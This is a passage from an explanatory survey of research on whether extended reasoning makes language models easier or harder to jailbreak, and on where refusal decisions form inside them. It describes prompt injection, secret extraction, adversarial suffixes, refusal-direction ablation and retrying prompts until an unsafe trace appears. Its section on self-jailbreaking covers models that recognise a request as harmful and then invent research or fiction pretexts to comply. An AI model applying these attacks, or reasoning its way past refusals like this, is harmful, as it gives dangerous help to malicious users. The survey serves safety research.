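More thinking can reduce the first term but does little to reduce the second, so the measured rate levels off above zero even if the model applies its own reading of the rule perfectly.

Zaremba and colleagues say a model can respond safely only if it separates instructions from other text, a safety rule exists, the model knows the rule, and it applies the rule to the case in front of it. Their results concern only the last condition. They compare the model to a judge, who may make better decisions with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

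This explanation is plausible, but it lets a developer reclassify some successful attacks as permitted answers. The attacker model's successes may include both harmless answers and answers that gave a malicious user what they wanted, and the published success rates don't separate the two.

### Thinking too little or too long

Reasoning models usually decide for themselves how long to think, so an attacker can try to shorten the reasoning trace. Zaremba and colleagues tested such an attack and found it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A company can watch for this attack because an unusually short trace is easy to detect.

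Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every thinking setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of traces for that setting than in traces of median length. They suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this by giving it a distracting problem.

This is consistent with the finding that higher settings are safer on average. Within one setting, the model determines how long its reasoning trace is, and harder or more confusing prompts may cause both longer traces and more failures. Deciding early to refuse also shortens the trace.

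### Open models and visible traces

OpenAI's experiments left open whether smaller models with public parameters would benefit too. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 such models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. They set the length of each reasoning trace, using budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its limit, they cut it off and prompted the model for its answer. When a trace was about to end early, they prompted the model to continue.

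The researchers ran three tests and judged each twice, by the final answer and by the reasoning trace alone. The table gives examples of how the share of attacks the models resisted changed as the thinking budget grew.

| Test | Judged by the answer | Judged by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction hidden in a document | QwQ-32B: about 35% → 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% → below 20% |
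| Keeping a password secret | QwQ-32B: about 60% → 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: fell by roughly 60% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Models fell by 20–40% |

In the first two tests, the prompt contained explicit rules about which instructions to follow or what to keep secret. Longer thinking gave the model more chance to notice and apply those rules, as in OpenAI's experiments. The third test's prompt had no such rules, so the model had to rely on its training. That test also used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, so its flat result is weak evidence about whether thinking helps against disguised requests.

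Wu and colleagues call the decline in the last column an "inverse scaling law", and they give a mathematical argument for it. Suppose that each new token has at least a probability p of introducing forbidden text, whatever came before it. Then for a trace of L tokens:

P(forbidden text in the trace) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing forbidden text, a 100-token trace would have about a 1% chance of containing some, and a 16,000-token trace about an 80% chance. Even if the chance varied from token to token, the total probability couldn't fall as a trace grew, because new tokens don't remove what the model has already written.

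The argument is about whether forbidden text leaks anywhere in the trace, even if the model goes on to reject it. For example, a trace might repeat a password while concluding that the answer must not contain it. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the final answers became safer or stayed about the same while the traces got worse. The assumption of a constant minimum risk is also doubtful, because a model that has firmly decided to refuse may have almost no chance of writing harmful instructions afterwards. A 100-token trace may also look safe mainly because it is too short to contain much.

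How much the leakage matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who hides an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final output, so they may gain nothing if the model follows the instruction only in its trace. An attacker who wants a password succeeds as soon as it appears anywhere they can read it. Someone who makes a harmful request can use detailed instructions in a visible trace even if the final answer is a refusal.

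Hiding the trace removes most of this problem, but attackers have sometimes extracted hidden traces. Some models can also use tools while they think, so a mistake in the trace can cause an action before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models they could call outside services from within the trace. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attempt to trigger an unsafe call with a 100-token budget, but only about 87% with 8,000 tokens. The models had no built-in ability to call tools this way, so a real system might behave differently.

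### Models that already have some protection

Thinking helped much less when the attack was in an image. Zaremba and colleagues showed photographs with small, deliberate distortions to a version of o1 that can read images. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little thinking and 39% of the time at the highest level of thinking the researchers reported.

To explain this, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. It predicts that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If the input is too unfamiliar, the model misreads it, and further reasoning builds on the mistake. Models already trained on attacked inputs should therefore gain the most from thinking.

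In one example, they distorted a photograph of a water bird, the American coot, and asked three image models to describe it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to name the subject from each description alone. A model with no special protection described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it thought. The most protected model described a black bird. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird when it thought briefly and the right one when it thought longer.

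The researchers then tested models on 200 distorted images and the originals. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy when the model answered immediately and the second is accuracy when it reasoned first.

| Model | Training on attacked images | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
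| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

The two larger models had to choose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. On distorted images, reasoning improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount only in the two models with special training. That alone is weak evidence, because LLaVA, which lacked this training, gained 6.5 points and FARE, which had it, gained 9.5, a small difference with only 200 images. The comparison with the original images is more convincing, because distortion reduced the benefit of reasoning by 4.5 to 6 points in all three models without special training and did not reduce it in the two with it.

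In a second experiment, the attacker had full access to the model and used a program to alter an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. McDonald and colleagues added a defensive instruction to the prompt and repeated it up to five times. With large alterations allowed, this raised the average number of steps needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most protected model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the unprotected one. The lightly trained model's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 when the attacker was limited to smaller alterations, closer to those in its training. Repeating an instruction uses more computation but isn't thinking, so these results support the hypothesis about computation in general more than a claim about longer traces.

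A third test used an open reasoning model and traces of up to thousands of tokens. Longer thinking barely helped until the researchers trained the model's image-processing component on attacked images. Versions trained with more weight on attacked images started out more robust but gained less from thinking, possibly because training had already produced most of the available improvement.

All these experiments involved images, and none measured refusals. The hypothesis may also apply to adversarial suffixes or unfamiliar ciphers, which can disrupt how a model reads its input. It fits role-play and false claims of authority less well, because a model can fully understand such a prompt and still make the wrong decision.

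### How far the three studies agree

| | Zaremba and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | McDonald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a successful attack | A wrong or forbidden final answer | A forbidden final answer or, in a separate analysis, forbidden text in the trace | A wrong label or a chosen false answer about an image |
| What the attacker could see | Usually only replies; the parameters for tuned vectors | Only the answer, then the whole trace | Other models' parameters for the 200 images; the target's own in the step-by-step attacks |
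| The models' training | OpenAI's safety training, but none against these attacks | Open reasoning models, two with added safety training | From no training on attacked images to a great deal |

The first two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest. When they judged final answers, both found that thinking helps a model follow a clear rule, but neither found a reliable gain where harm is ambiguous. The opposite trend, in which thinking makes a model less safe, appears only when the attacker can read the trace or the trace can trigger actions. McDonald and colleagues add a likely reason why extra thinking can fail to help even with a clear task, such as naming an object.

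The three studies leave the effect on jailbreaks less certain. The best evidence that thinking helps comes from tests of OpenAI's models with known jailbreaks and human testers, and OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to think about its safety rules. Tests of other companies' models often suggest that thinking makes them easier to jailbreak.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave 2,000 harmful prompts from a jailbreak collection to three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which lets users turn thinking off. It found that turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion one, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion one. However, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that, in the same family, thinking made the smallest model and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier but made mid-sized models safer.

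In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2025) tested four smaller Qwen3 models with four kinds of attack. On AdvBench requests, thinking raised the attack success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 0.8% to 9.2% with adversarial suffixes and from 22.9% to 40.2% with AutoDAN. Some of this increase may be leakage, because the example of a harmful reply in the grading instructions included a model's thinking. The paper also gives almost identical AutoDAN figures for two different sets of requests, which suggests a copying error. Leakage is unlikely to explain the results in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, though, because that paper reports harmful answers.

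Safety training may explain the difference between o1 and Qwen3. More thinking helps a model apply a rule only if the model knows the rule and recalls it. Otherwise, it may spend the extra time working out how to be helpful. But none of these studies varied safety training and the thinking budget together on text jailbreaks, so this remains a guess.

### Tests on newer models

The most detailed test from 2026 supports the view that more thinking makes a model harder to jailbreak. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete pieces and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. In some versions, they scattered the pieces through a long book. They ran OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models at three thinking settings. The table shows the share of safe replies.

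| Thinking setting | GPT-OSS 120B, pieces only | GPT-OSS 120B, 64,000 tokens of text | GPT-OSS 20B, 16,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 76% |

The highest setting made the larger model only slightly safer when it saw just the pieces, but much safer when it had to find them in a long text. Even then, more than a third of its replies were unsafe. Replies counted as unsafe only if they got the maximum harm score of 5, so some of the "safe" replies may still have given partial help.

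The smaller model's traces suggest why thinking helped. At the low setting, traces averaged only 311 characters, and in 72.7% of cases the model put the request together and answered it without recognising the harm. At the high setting, it did so in 13.0% of cases. Replies that noted the danger but complied anyway also fell, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Fu and colleagues caution that this does not prove better recognition caused the whole improvement.

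Thinking has a clear use against this attack, since the model has to put the pieces together before it can judge the request. But layered ciphers also have to be reconstructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse against them with thinking on. OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also included a jailbreak scenario in which the models did better with reasoning off. Predicting the effect of thinking therefore requires knowing something about the model as well as the type of attack.

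There is less evidence for other recent models. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports that its automated attack succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, 23% at low and 0% at medium. This uneven pattern doesn't look like a gradual benefit from thinking, and a safeguard outside the model could have caused the sudden drop at medium.

Two sources cover injected instructions rather than jailbreaks. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reused attacks on GPT-5.4-mini after raising its reasoning setting to medium. Their success rate fell substantially but not to zero, and attacks designed for the new setting might have worked better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives attack success rates of 0.43% with extended thinking and 0.39% without it when the model operated a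 computer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% without it. Thinking can add little robustness to a model that already resists almost every attack.

Developers do not always test safety at the settings where their models are most capable. OpenAI reported in its August 2026 *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it runs all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because these account for most use, and runs its capability tests at maximum effort. The published safety results would understate GPT-5.6's safety at higher settings if thinking makes it safer, but they would miss the problem if thinking makes some jailbreaks easier, as it did with Qwen3. Someone who wanted expert help with an attack would probably choose the highest setting.

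## How a reasoning model decides to refuse

Thinking makes some models harder to jailbreak and others easier, and part of the reason may be when the model decides whether to refuse. An ordinary chat model has to decide by the first words of its answer. A reasoning model could decide while reading the prompt, during the thinking trace, or as it moves from the trace to the answer. Researchers study this mostly on open-weight models, because they can read and change the model's internal state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at each token.

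### What the first thinking token reveals

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora argued in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026) that whether a model refuses is largely settled before any visible thinking. They tested the open-weight reasoning models Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. Their 2,500 harmful prompts came from two collections of adversarial requests, and their 2,885 harmless prompts came from collections that tend to trigger mistaken refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it as one.

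The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the first token of the trace, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this state whether the final answer would be a refusal. For this part they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts, and they tested the probe only on prompts left out of its training data.

The probe's performance is reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model refused than to a randomly chosen prompt that it answered. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when harmful and harmless prompts were tested separately. When it had to label each prompt as a refusal or an answer, it was right 76–88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

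A probe given only the text of the first token predicted very little, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. One likely reason is that many traces open the same way whatever follows. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to reason by imitating its traces). The vast majority of replies began with a word like "Okay", even when the model went on to refuse.

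Decisions unrelated to safety can also be detected early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a reasoning model would use a tool before the model began writing its trace. When they pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its trace.

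### How little changes after the first fifth

Ri and colleagues next measured what the rest of the trace adds. They generated eight traces for each prompt, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each one, and sampled eight final answers from every partial trace. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, then

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the partial traces

The measure 4q(1 − q) reaches its maximum of 1 when q = 0.5, meaning that the partial trace leads to refusal half the time. It falls to 0.36 when q = 0.9 and to about 0.08 when q = 0.98. It is also close to zero for a partial trace that almost always leads to compliance, because it reflects how consistent the answers are, not whether they are refusals.

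All four models scored below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the reasoning trace, and lower with more of it. If every partial trace had the same score, 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the answers from each one agreed. Since the figure is an average, it could also mean that the answer was still undecided for a fifth of the traces and completely settled for the rest.

Ri and colleagues also had three frontier models label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. They found that 71–92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already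 agreed. A trace can therefore appear to weigh whether to refuse when the outcome is already almost certain.

Some of those switches may have been labelling errors, because all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a mislabelled sentence would have no effect. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction its text suggested 87–98% of the time. So the trace can influence the outcome, but in these models it seldom did so through a visible switch.

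The researchers also compared 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on against 32 with thinking off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. No model improved on both ASR and over-refusal with thinking on. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. This fits earlier experiments in which thinking made several Qwen3 models riskier and GPT-OSS safer, but it suggests that some of GPT-OSS's extra safety comes from general caution.

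### What existing safety measures change

Several defences assume that a model will behave more safely if it thinks about safety. Ri and colleagues tested nine of them. Three insert reminders or checks into the trace, and six retrain the model. None improved both rates on any of the four models.

The table shows two of the nine. One puts a short safety reminder at the start of the trace. The other, RAPO, retrains the model to do more safety analysis on riskier prompts. In each cell, the first figure is the ASR and the second is the over-refusal rate.

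| Model | No added defence | Safety reminder | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% | 34.7%, 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 30.7%, 49.1% | 17.7%, 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 31.9%, 71.9% | 55.4%, 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5%, 44.9% | 22.5%, 48.8% | 44.0%, 67.5% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. But their test is strict, because it requires a defence to lower both the rate of answering harmful prompts and the rate of refusing harmless ones. The sum of the two rates shows how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A lower sum is better, and a model that refused prompts at random would get 100% however often it refused. RAPO improved the sum from 92.9% to 69.7% for Qwen3 and from 91.8% to 67.6% for Olmo, but raised it above 100% for Phi and GPT-OSS. RAPO was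 originally built around Qwen3, and Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for Phi and GPT-OSS, which may explain part of the difference.

The sums also show how hard these prompts were. Without added defences, Qwen3 and Olmo did little better than random refusal.

All three reminders and checks cut the number of times Olmo switched sides in its traces by more than 60%, and switches that affected the outcome fell about as much. Ri and colleagues see this drop as suppressed deliberation. It is not necessarily a fault, since a model that correctly refuses at once doesn't need to switch sides.

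### Predicting a decision and making it

An outcome can be predictable before it is settled. Someone who reads a user's question to the newspaper's crossword chatbot could predict that it will refuse, even if the chatbot decides to refuse only by thinking the question through. The probe may likewise be predicting the outcome from the prompt, since the internal state at the first thinking token reflects the whole prompt. Ri and colleagues' text-only comparison does not rule this out, because it used the first token the model wrote, not the prompt.

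Continuation variance also does not capture one way thinking can affect refusal. Suppose half of the traces for a prompt always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance. The variance within each trace is zero, so the average across traces is zero, even though the trace fully determines whether the model refuses.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the models resumed thinking after each cut or had to answer at once. If they had to answer at once, the measure could be near zero at both 20% and 100% even if a trace almost always led to refusal at 20% and compliance at 100%. In a separate test, the researchers forced an answer at each cut, and most models became more compliant as they kept more of the trace, so the later parts had some effect.

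Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt depend on its reasoning trace. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each prompt, they generated five traces and five answers per trace, then scored the answers with StrongREJECT's grader. In all four models, the answers varied less when the researchers kept the trace fixed than when the model could write a new one, and on some prompts the trace almost entirely determined the outcome.

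The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Ri and colleagues use a probe to compare different prompts, and many prompts produce nearly the same outcome each time they are run. Yamaguchi and colleagues show that for some prompts the outcome depends on which trace the model writes. An attacker could exploit these prompts by resending them until the model wrote a favourable trace.

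To find when the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 unstable prompts for each of two models and had the model rewrite the rest of its trace after each sentence. With a Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one prompt, the model consistently refused after an opening that described someone asking the question, but complied nearly every time after a very similar opening in which it took up the question as its own. It mostly refused after a third opening, also written as its own task, so no simple rule about wording explains the effect.

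With GPT-OSS, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the distilled model may have learned to imitate deliberation without using it to decide, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about safety rules. The models also differ in size, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

The timing also differs in models that received no safety training alongside their reasoning training. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied versions of s1, a family of Qwen models trained further on about 1,000 worked problems in science and mathematics. Their probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was about 50 before the trace began and 75–80 at the end. F1 and AUROC are not directly comparable, but the steady rise suggests that much of the decision took shape during the trace.

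Chan and colleagues' probe also predicted the answer better than people or GPT-4.1 did from reading the trace. The people found the task tiring, and some relied on irrelevant cues such as the trace's length. Reading the trace is therefore an unreliable way to predict behavior, at least in these models.

None of this work shows whether frontier models decide early. Ri and colleagues' four main models have at most 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues used adversarial harmful prompts, but they did not compare plain requests with disguised versions or one style of attack with another. So their results can't show whether a successful jailbreak usually changes the model's internal state before thinking starts or misdirects the thinking itself.

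### Whether one internal direction controls refusal

Research on ordinary chat models had suggested that refusal depends on something close to a single switch. Researchers take the average internal state on harmful requests that the model refuses and subtract the average on harmless ones:

refusal direction = average state (refused harmful requests) − average state (harmless requests)

Removing this direction from those models' internal states largely stopped them from refusing and did little other damage, while adding it made them refuse more. Huang and colleagues' suffix search looked for text that reduced activity along the same direction when added to the prompt, without editing the internal state directly.

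Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four of their reasoning models, but less reliably than in chat models. The removal also typically reduced scores on reasoning tests by 5–30%.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether the thinking trace interferes with steering a model away from refusal. They used 100 harmful requests that a Llama model distilled from R1 normally refuses, and subtracted the refusal direction from the model's internal state.

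| Intervention | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Steering, with the original trace kept | 39% |
| Steering, with no trace | 70% |
| Steering while the model writes a new trace | 94% |
| The trace written under steering, but no steering during the answer | 48% |

Steering worked much better without the original trace, which suggests that the trace protects the refusal. But when steering also affected the writing of the trace, the trace helped produce compliance, and in almost half of cases it did so even after steering had stopped. A trace can therefore support or undermine a refusal, depending on its content.

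The experiment covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters. It also didn't include a run with the trace removed and no steering, so removing the trace could itself have weakened the refusals. That seems unlikely, because *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that models of this kind refuse more often when their thinking is cut short.

GPT-OSS 20B seems even less dependent on a single direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one direction reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing another reversed none. Removing a third eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had more success with the same model, so the result depends on how researchers choose the direction and which answers they count.

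The idea that a single direction controls refusal was probably a simplification even for chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, which does not write a thinking trace. But removing one direction calculated from a mixture of these kinds still suppressed refusals broadly.

All these interventions require access to the model's weights, so they are tampering rather than jailbreaks. But prompts can affect the same signals. According to earlier research that Yang, Meier and colleagues cite, a long stretch of harmless reasoning can weaken refusal.

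### Where the refusal signal fades

Although the first token predicts the outcome well, a model's internal signal of refusal can still change during the trace. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every token. In reasoning models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose while the model worked on a harmful request and stayed high, at a level similar to that of safer models, until it dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

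Yin and colleagues call this drop a "refusal cliff". They conclude that such models recognise harm and intend to refuse, but something suppresses the intention at the end. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the ASR to below 10%. Phi and Qwen3 models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

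The heads experiment is good evidence that the end of the trace matters, but the evidence that the models had intended to refuse is weaker. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to everyday ones, so a high score in the middle of a trace may only mean that the text concerns something harmful.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful without deciding to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used a method that expresses a medical model's internal states in words. While the model was still reading, signs of concern appeared for 11 of 14 unsafe requests that it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared for only 5 of the 14 at that stage, but for all 14 once the model was writing. For six other unsafe requests, the same signs of concern appeared, but the model never moved to refuse. These are small numbers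 from one specialised setting.

Yang, Yu and colleagues place the loss of refusal at the start of the trace rather than the end, in some of the same distilled models. They compared three distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Refusal signals were fairly similar in both groups while the models read a harmful request, but fell in the distilled models at the first token they generated. Starting the trace with a single safety-related word cut the ASR on StrongREJECT requests from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for a Qwen model.

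Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found that in two distilled models and GPT-OSS 20B, the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts were further apart at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning trace. They suggest this is because training usually rewards safe answers rather than safe reasoning.

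These results conflict less once we separate what each study compared.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Prompts refused and prompts answered | Far apart at the start of the trace, closer in the middle, far apart again at the end |
| Yin and colleagues | Refusal score at each point, in weakly trained models | High during the trace, low just before the answer |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Distilled models and related chat models, on harmful requests | A gap opens at the first token |
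| Zhou and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts | Further apart at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace |

For example, a distilled model's refusal signal could be weaker than a chat model's from the first token and still drop further at the end. Ri and colleagues found that traces ending in refusal and traces ending in compliance look alike in the middle, which may be because every trace about a harmful request discusses the harm.

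A successful repair at one point doesn't show that the fault began there. The first word of a trace influences the rest of it, and the trace's last few tokens influence the whole answer, so changing either can restore a refusal even if the fault arose elsewhere. A repair can also work by making the model more cautious in general. When Yang, Yu and colleagues started the Llama model's trace with a longer safety phrase, its error rate on a test of over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 22.4%.

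A safe answer can also follow an unsafe trace, or the reverse. On StrongREJECT's requests, Zhou and colleagues found no mismatches of either kind for GPT-OSS, but found them in 24% and 26% of cases for the two distilled models.

### Models that talk themselves into answering

Some reasoning models recognise a request as harmful and then reason their way to answering it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in open models from several families after ordinary reasoning training on mathematics, science or code. When given StrongREJECT's plain requests, with no jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% before this training and 60–95% afterwards. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful even if it scored only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of those answers may have given little help, but they judged the earlier models in the same way.

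In a typical trace, the model notes that the request is illegal, then assumes, without any hint from the user, that it is for research or fiction. Similarly, the crossword chatbot might recall that it must not reveal today's answers, then decide that the user is probably the puzzle's editor. The model itself supplies the same pretexts that people use in linguistic attacks.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95–99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of self-persuasion cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The researchers also found none of the excuses' usual phrases in the training data for s1.1, one of the models they tested, so the excuses did not come directly from the training examples.

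To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach tracked two signals inside the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, one for its tendency to comply and one for the perceived harmfulness of the request. In 102 cases, they stopped at a sentence containing an excuse and had the model rewrite it until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance signal | Change in perceived harm |
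|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is strong evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trace is only for show. It doesn't directly contradict Ri and colleagues, though, because the rewriting test measured internal signals, not final answers, and a sentence can shift those signals without changing the answer. In a separate experiment, Yong and Bach raised the perceived-harm signal after an excuse and the model refused more often, so a large enough change in the signal does affect the answer.

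Self-persuasion accounted for between 20% and 60% of the successful requests, depending on the model, so other causes explain much of the harm. Yong and Bach also found that reasoning training had made s1.1 more inclined to comply before it wrote any of its trace. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's state before it starts thinking matters a great deal. The excuses s1.1 wrote in its trace then pushed it further toward complying.

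The problem was surprisingly easy to reduce. When the researchers retrained s1.1 with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety among its usual 1,000 training problems, it refused more than 95% of the requests in safety tests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe replies still had excuses in their reasoning traces, but the model no longer acted on them.

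## How developers make reasoning models harder to jailbreak

Retraining s1.1 on 50 examples of safety reasoning fixed most of its failures on plain requests, but jailbreaks are harder to stop. To prevent them, developers teach models to reason about written rules, train them against automated attackers, and put separate checks around them. Large companies usually do all three at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

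### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, the method the company had used to train its o-series models to refuse harmful requests. They blamed earlier failures partly on chat models having to respond instantly and to infer the rules from labelled examples without learning the text of the rules. Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also starts from written principles, but OpenAI says it uses them only to label training data.

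OpenAI begins with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and has the model produce its own training examples. Suppose the newspaper's rules allow its crossword chatbot to explain how anagrams work but not to give today's answers. The developer puts these rules in front of a user's request, and the model writes a thinking trace that refers to them, followed by a reply. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developer discards the bad ones. The developer then deletes the rules from the prompt and trains the chatbot on the request, the trace and the reply, so that the chatbot has to learn to recall the rules.

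During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers more requests, and a reward model with access to the rules scores its answers. Nobody has to write or label answers by hand, so OpenAI can produce training data in bulk.

The table shows some of the results in OpenAI's report on o1. Each figure is the share of cases that the model handled correctly.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
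| Standard harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
| Harder harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images | 48% | 96% |
| Refusing to give away a maths answer, with the rule in the system prompt | 33% | 95% |
| Refusing to say a forbidden phrase, with the rule in the system prompt and the trick in a developer message | 82% | 70% |

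On the harder requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.7% to 8%, and over-refusal on XSTest did not increase. The smaller o1-mini answered 93.2% of the same requests safely, so greater general ability probably doesn't explain the gain. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks collected from ChatGPT users, human testers and published research, and reported that the o1 models did significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT.

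The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their general training and in whether they reason, and OpenAI separately taught o1 which instructions take priority when messages conflict. That extra training probably explains much of the improvement on the maths test.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the results but points out that the test used jailbreaks designed for models without this training, and that attackers could develop new ones aimed at o1's reasoning. The post also objects that the method relies on a model to judge outputs during training, so a mistake in the initial set-up could grow. Even if the training works perfectly, it can't fix badly chosen rules, because it only teaches a model to follow them.

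### What later work found

Other researchers have since tried the method on open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several versions and cites a study in which simple reasoning examples gave models comparable safety, so the benefit may not depend on long or elaborate deliberation. Ri and colleagues' finding that small models often determine the outcome early is consistent with this.

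*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tested a common variation, in which a strong reasoning model writes the examples and a weaker chat model learns from them. The study combined seven teachers with six students of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers could also seriously damage a student's general performance; a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

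The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. An attacker who can retry therefore has many chances to get an unsafe answer.

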